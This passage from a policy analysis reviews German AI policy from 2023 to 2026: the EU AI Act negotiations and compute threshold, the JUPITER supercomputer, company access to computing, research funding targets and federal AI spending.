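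Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, called the proposal little more than lofty ethical principles, with no external check and no way to punish violations. This is slightly overstated, since the governments did suggest a supervisory body and possible later penalties. But they wrote only that the body "could" check the cards, and penalties would have come only after a long series of conditions was met. On 28 November, AI experts wrote to the German government to warn against dropping foundation models from the law.

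A day later, Jarzombek asked Brandenburg in the Bundestag research committee where the negotiations stood. Brandenburg said that the BMBF fully agreed with the three-country paper and considered the regulation of foundation models neither sensible nor useful. This went further than the plan, because a ban on regulating research does not cover a finished model that a company sells.

Brandenburg also objected to judging models by size, arguing that a megabyte was once a lot of data and that legislation is slow. He preferred a practical decision to a quick one. Christmann of the Greens called the joint position with France and Italy an important success, so it had support beyond the FDP.

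Brandenburg acknowledged that his ministry, the BMBF, had limited influence. It gave advice but did not lead the negotiations. The ministries for economic affairs and digital affairs were in charge of the subject for Germany. The BMBF gave its views through the government's internal coordination, where it also contributed to German positions on the Council of Europe's AI convention and the G7's work on advanced AI.

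### Research as a loophole

Sitte of the Left understood the wish to protect academic freedom through the research exemption, but she worried that companies could use their growing number of joint projects with scientists to avoid the AI Act. She saw a similar risk in health care and asked whether the negotiators should reconsider the exemption. Brandenburg replied that the text was not final and that the ministry would first wait for the outcome. He did not say how he would prevent the abuse she described.

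The adopted law closes much of this loophole. It exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and development on a product before it reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. A company can therefore develop diagnostic software with a university hospital under the exemption, but must comply with the law before selling the software.

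Some cases are still unclear. A joint project may have both scientific and commercial aims from the start, and authorities then have to decide what "sole purpose" means. A developer may also use a powerful model internally for a long time before releasing it.

The BMBF got the exemption it wanted, though it can take little credit. The Council had included a similar one in its own position in December 2022, so the ministry was asking for something both sides largely accepted.

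### The rules for general-purpose models

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, nine days after the committee meeting. Parliament gave its final approval on 13 March 2024, according to *Defining the Future*, a University of Luxembourg paper on the law's history. The AI Act sets two tiers of binding duties for developers of foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models.

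All providers must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must document their models and inform companies that build on them, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

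| Wish of the BMBF or the three governments | Adopted AI Act |
|---|---|
| Exemption for scientific research | Yes, if research is the sole purpose |
| Technically feasible requirements | Partly, through softer wording |
| Model cards for every foundation model | Yes, as binding documentation duties with exceptions for open-source models |
| Codes of conduct in place of other duties | No; a code of practice helps providers to show that they comply |
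| No separate tier for powerful models | No |
| No penalties at first | In effect yes, for the first year |

BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation* describes the law as having incorporated the three governments' approach. This is true of the documentation and, to some extent, of the code, but the governments did not get their way on binding duties and tiers.

The law presumes systemic risk when developers have used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model, or ten million billion billion. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations for a language model as

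6 × number of parameters × number of text pieces in training.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes 3.6 × 10^25, so the stricter duties apply.

Brandenburg was right that such a threshold becomes outdated. As chips become cheaper, more developers can train models above it, and better training methods let models below it match older ones above it. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, cites a count by the research institute Epoch AI of more than 30 models above the threshold in May 2026. It also says there were only about 12 in late April, but such a fast increase is hard to believe and probably reflects two different ways of counting.

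The law addresses this problem by letting the Commission change the threshold without new legislation. The Commission can also place a model that falls below the threshold in the stricter tier because of its abilities or reach, and a provider whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The threshold is therefore a first filter, and Brandenburg's objection would have been stronger against a fixed limit. Still, the filter works only if the Commission keeps up with the technology.

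### What applied by December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU has since postponed a different part of the law. Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that a provisional deal reached in May would weaken and delay some of industry's duties. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

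The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI inside products such as machines start on 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists two new bans that took effect on 2 December 2026, one on AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent and one on systems that create child sexual abuse material.

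Late technical standards were one main reason for the delay, which supports the BMBF's 2023 warning that the requirements would need workable standards. Still, the result is almost the reverse of what the ministry wanted. The duties for models, which Brandenburg had rejected, are in force, while most rules for high-risk uses, where he thought regulation belonged, are still to come.

Germany was also late in setting up its own supervision. Member states should have named their authorities by August 2025. The Bundestag scheduled its vote on the implementing law for 11 June 2026, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

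Chancellor Friedrich Merz's government, in office since May 2025, has kept the emphasis on opportunity. At its digital summit in November 2026, Merz spoke of an "epochal" change that would shift power and resources on a vast scale. In *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a commentary on the summit, Leisegang (2026) complained that the government had again talked about growth and data use and missed the chance to discuss how society should regulate AI. Unternehmen-Heute's *Gefahren durch KI* reports that the digital ministry under Karsten Wildberger has also opposed halting AI development in Europe, despite louder warnings about the risks.

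## What became of the promises, 2024 to 2026

Stark-Watzinger had exactly one year to carry out the plan after publishing it. On 6 November 2024, Chancellor Scholz dismissed his finance minister, Christian Lindner of the FDP, after a long dispute over the budget, and the coalition collapsed. Stark-Watzinger left office the next day. Cem Özdemir of the Greens then ran the BMBF while remaining agriculture minister, until the new government took over. In the early election of February 2025, the FDP lost all its seats. The legislative period for which the BMBF had promised €1.6 billion ended about half a year early, before the Bundestag had passed a budget for 2025.

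Merz's government took office on 6 May 2025 and moved responsibility for schools to the family ministry. The research ministry gained technology and space, and Dorothee Bär of the CSU became its minister. The Bundesregierung's *Forschungsförderung des Bundes ressortübergreifend* (2025) includes questions from AfD members, who put the draft 2026 budget for research and universities at about €16.5 billion and complained that this sum had barely changed for years.

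The new government set out its research policy in July 2025 in the Hightech Agenda, a programme for key technologies. Its AI roadmap, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), followed in May 2026. In it, the BMFTR sets dated milestones under four goals: economic value, computing and data capacity, innovation, and health care. For example, AI is supposed to account for 10 per cent of Germany's economic output by 2030. The ministry does not mention the AI Action Plan but continues many of its measures. As in 2023, all federal measures depend on available funding.

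### JUPITER and its successors

The BMBF's most concrete promise was to start up JUPITER, an exascale computer in Jülich, from the fourth quarter of 2024. The ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia each paid about a quarter of the €500 million cost, and EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, paid half. Chancellor Friedrich Merz inaugurated the machine on 5 September 2025, eight months after the end of the promised quarter.

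In November 2026, JUPITER was still one of the world's five fastest supercomputers and the most powerful in Europe, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers*. Two research projects that ran on it were nominated for the Gordon Bell awards, the best-known prizes in supercomputing. In 2023, the BMBF had ranked Germany only sixth in the world for total supercomputer performance, behind Finland and Italy.

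A smaller section of JUPITER, with 162 nodes, came later. HardverFokusz.hu's *Épül a Jupiter, Európa első exascale gépe* (2026) reported in September that SiPearl had begun delivering the European-designed processors for it. This matters little for AI, which mainly needs the large section with graphics processors. That section has 5,884 nodes with four Nvidia chips each, or 23,536 chips in total, less than a quarter of the minimum of 100,000 that LAION had called for.

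What this means in practice depends on the model. The model with 400 billion parameters from the AI Act example needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations for its training. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a realistic rate for this kind of work, the time on the whole of JUPITER is

3.6 × 10^25 ÷ (23,536 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.8 million seconds, or 44 days.

Training would take about ten days with 100,000 of the same chips. JUPITER is big enough to train a model this big, about the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model that Meta released in 2024. But climate researchers, physicists and brain scientists also need the machine. With a tenth of it, an AI project would need almost 15 months for the same training, and the model would be out of date before it was finished.

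In November 2023, the German government expected the next two computers, Blue Lion in Munich and Herder in Stuttgart, in 2026 and 2027. The BMFTR now plans to start up both in 2027. The 2023 plan described them as exascale machines, but the roadmap gives no performance figure for either.

### Access for companies

Germany's public supercomputers mainly serve science. Researchers usually apply for computing time with a project description, experts assess the applications, and the centre allots a fixed number of hours. This works well for a simulation planned a year ahead but badly for a start-up, which may need a hundred chips next week and cannot say how many it will need the week after.

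In a reply in February 2024, the German government said the public computers were powerful enough to train large language models for research, but acknowledged that companies, especially smaller ones, had too little capacity for large models. It also rejected the KI Bundesverband's LEAM proposal for a dedicated AI data centre. It said the proposal had turned out to be unsuitable, without explaining why, and that there was no money for it.

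EU state-aid rules make it harder to open the existing machines to companies, since they restrict public support that gives one company an advantage over its competitors. If a start-up used 100 chips for twelve weeks without paying, it would receive about 200,000 chip-hours, worth around €400,000 at a market price of €2 an hour. A company may generally receive only €300,000 over three years without further checks. The centre can still help if the work qualifies as research under an exemption or if the company pays, but someone has to establish this in each case, and for a small firm the paperwork may take more time than the computing.

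The BMFTR is keeping the BMBF's four AI service centres and wants to extend their services to more regions and subjects. It also wants the centres to work with the AI factories, which the EU has been setting up since 2024 to give start-ups and smaller companies computing time and advice at public supercomputers. Stuttgart and Jülich each have one. The AI factories resemble the European AI service centre that was under discussion when the BMBF published its plan.

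The Jülich factory was still building up its services in late 2026. In September it launched a new website and invited start-ups to take part in a survey (Forschungszentrum Jülich, *JAIF News*, 2026). In October it began to expand its services through Nvidia's support programme for start-ups (Forschungszentrum Jülich, *JUPITER AI Factory Collaborates with NVIDIA to Support Startups and SMEs*). Start-ups can now use one of the world's fastest computers, which was hardly possible in 2023. Commercial use of the Munich and Stuttgart machines is still only an intention in the roadmap.

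The European industrial computer that the BMBF wanted to bring to Germany does not appear in the roadmap. Instead, the government is supporting German bids for an AI gigafactory, a much larger data centre that companies would run with public support. It expects at least one to start operating in Germany in early 2028. The European Commission has described gigafactories as sites with around 100,000 advanced AI chips, so LAION's number has become European policy. The American company xAI already had a cluster of that size in 2024, about four years before the German gigafactory is due to open.

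### Women and young researchers

The BMBF had wanted a "funding pipeline" to support young AI researchers from their studies to a professorship, with women making up at least 50 per cent. Its main new measure was funding for research groups led by women, and it published the guideline for this on 15 September 2023. It was then already supporting 42 groups of early-career AI researchers.

Groups under the new guideline could hardly have started before 2024 and normally run for several years, so it is too early to judge them by their research. In its roadmap, the BMFTR mentions junior research groups as one of several measures of recent years, but does not give the number led by women. It also mentions the Zuse Schools, which train graduate students in AI. The ministry wants to consolidate and expand these programmes, partly through the Global Minds Initiative, which recruits researchers from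 abroad.

The 50 per cent target has been replaced by a milestone to raise the share of women among AI graduates, researchers and developers "significantly" by 2030. The old target was probably out of reach for a funding programme. Only about a fifth of computer science students in Germany are women, so a ministry that fills half of its later posts with women has to draw on a much smaller group, or recruit from other subjects and countries. It can do this for a few dozen research groups, but changing the whole field would have to start in schools, which the Länder run. A more modest number would still have been better than none, because any small increase can now count as progress.

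### Generative models

The BMBF's goal of making Germany a leading player in large generative models had little new money behind it. The federal government expected to have about €10 million in 2024 for new AI grants from the budget line for information technology and software, the line most likely to fund research on models. That was far too little to train a leading model, although it covered only the first year of projects that would cost more over their full term.

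The best-known German language model from a public project in these years was Teuken-7B. OpenGPT-X, a project funded by the economics ministry rather than the research ministry, released it in November 2024. Its developers trained it on text in all 24 official EU languages, partly using an older supercomputer in Jülich. With seven billion parameters, it was less than a fiftieth the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model. It was useful for research and for companies that wanted an open European model, but it did not make Germany a leading developer of language models.

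The planned foundation models for science have made more visible progress. The Helmholtz Association, which includes the Jülich centre, started a Foundation Model Initiative in 2024. One of its projects, HClimRep, is developing a model for climate research.

The roadmap shows that the general goal was still years away in May 2026. The BMFTR wants to provide access to one powerful foundation model in Germany by 2027, which does not require Germany to build a leading one. By 2028, it wants at least three European "frontier AI labs" to develop new kinds of models, with support from SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation. A leading model from Germany, or from Europe with German participation, is supposed to follow by 2030. In 2023, the BMBF had listed such a model as something to work towards, without a date.

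Some of the plan's research ideas have survived the change of government. The BMFTR has a new funding initiative for the foundations of AI methods, with a focus on hybrid AI. The ministry also lists funding for neurobiologically inspired AI, which was only planned in November 2023.

### The research data law

The BMBF's promised research data law was also meant to help researchers link data from different sources. To test whether a training course helps unemployed people, for instance, a researcher may need the employment agency's list of participants and another authority's records of their later wages. Even if each authority can release its own data for research, neither may be allowed to combine the two sets. A law can permit such linking under fixed conditions and name an office to do it securely.

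The ministry consulted researchers and institutions on the law in 2023 and in early 2024 published its main points, which included a central office through which researchers could use and link detailed official statistics. The coalition collapsed before the government sent a bill to the Bundestag. Merz's coalition took up the project again in its 2025 agreement.

In its AI roadmap a year later, the BMFTR calls data a "current bottleneck" for AI but does not mention the research data law. It plans data networks in important fields by 2030. The more specific plans come from the health ministry. On 11 March 2026, the cabinet approved a bill on medical registers that also covers the use of register data to develop AI. From 2027, developers are supposed to be able to train and test models on health insurance data inside a secure research data centre. A common pseudonym that will let researchers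 link a patient's records from different sources is due in 2029.

Health is a sensible place to start, since hospitals and insurers hold a great deal of data that AI developers cannot easily use. But these measures do nothing for researchers who need wage records or who study schools or traffic. For them, the BMBF's 2023 promise was still unfulfilled when the ministry published the roadmap.

### The measurable targets

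The BMBF called several of its goals concrete, but it set no deadlines for the goals in the table and gave few usable baseline figures.

| Goal in 2023 | Starting point in the plan | Successor in the 2026 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| More AI publications than Britain | Germany among the top five or six nations | None |
| Twice as many AI patents, level with Japan and South Korea | Fifth to seventh place | None |
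| AI among the top ten user groups of supercomputers | None given | None |
| Substantially more companies using AI | 15 per cent | Over 50 per cent of smaller manufacturers by 2029 |

The patent goal, for example, is hard to assess because the BMBF gave Germany's rank but not the number of patents it wanted to double. The starting figure can differ several times over depending on the database and on whether one counts applications or granted patents. Doubling the German number would also not be enough to catch up with Japan if Japan's grew as well. The publication goal at least has a fixed comparison in Britain, but the result still depends on which papers count as AI research.

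Only the use of AI in companies has clearly risen. In Bitkom's surveys, the share of companies using AI rose from 15 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024 and 36 per cent in 2025. Germany's statistical office, which also includes companies with 10 to 19 employees, put the share at 26 per cent for 2025. The BMBF can take little credit for this, since AI use rose across Europe as chatbots improved and appeared in ordinary office software.

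The new target for manufacturers is harder to meet than it looks from the percentages, because it counts only companies that use AI in their core processes. A machine builder whose staff write e-mails with a chatbot may count as an AI user in a survey, but it would count towards the target only if it used AI in design or production, for example to detect faulty parts.

The OECD database entry *AI Action Plan*, from June 2026, lists the plan as active and not evaluated. Many of the individual programmes were still active, but by then the roadmap had replaced the plan as a policy document.

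### What the ministry spent

The federal government's published figures are more informative about its total AI spending than about the BMBF's share. In February 2024, the government reported that all ministries together had invested €1.54 billion in AI in 2022 and 2023 and had committed another €836 million to specific projects for 2024.

| Purpose (€ million) | 2022 and 2023 | Yearly average | Committed for 2024 |
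|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | 730 | 365 | 336 |
| Start-ups and smaller companies | 209 | 104.5 | 53 |
| Infrastructure | 182 | 91 | 61 |
| Professorships | 28 | 14 | 26 |
| All AI spending, including items without a clear category | 1,540 | 770 | 836 |

Funding for start-ups and smaller companies seems to have halved in 2024, although the BMBF wanted to strengthen this area. The real drop may be smaller, because the year had only just begun and ministries could still approve more projects. They also could not assign 43 per cent of the 2024 money to a category, compared with 25 per cent before. The total was also small compared with what some researchers wanted. In autumn 2023, a holder of a Humboldt professorship had called for ten times as much AI funding. The government replied that its existing measures largely matched the professors' recommendations.

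The BMBF itself had little room for new AI projects in 2024. In November 2023, the federal government gave figures for that year's new AI grants from three of the ministry's budget lines: about €10 million for information technology and software, €2.9 million for digital health and €2.4 million for IT security. Together these made up about 3 per cent of the AI budget planned for the year. The government planned no new AI projects under most of the other lines. Existing commitments and the permanent funding of institutes took up nearly all the rest of the budget.

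The Constitutional Court's ruling of 15 November 2023 forced the government to rework the 2024 budget. The BMBF had to save €200 million, about 1 per cent of its total budget. The SPD parliamentary group considered this a mild result in *Einzelplan für Bildung und Forschung im Hauhaltsausschuss beschlossen* (2024), but criticised the postponement of part of the decision about where to save. The Bundestag had raised the ministry's general savings target, which requires it to spend less by the end of the year without naming the programmes in advance. Such a cut can delay a new grant or shrink a programme without appearing as a cut to AI.

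In March 2024, the German government still could not say how much money would be available for new AI projects in 2025. After the coalition collapsed, the ministries worked under provisional budget rules for most of 2025, which let them meet existing obligations but made it difficult to start anything new. The Bundestag did not pass the 2025 budget until that September, under Chancellor Merz.

It also remained difficult to separate old money from new after the plan ended. In 2026, members of the Bundestag asked which Hightech Agenda measures had begun before 6 May 2025, and how much of the announced money the research ministry (BMFTR) had approved and paid out by 1 April 2026. In answer to the question about money, the federal government pointed to the ministry's many projects that contribute to the agenda and to further indirect contributions from research institutes with permanent federal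 funding.
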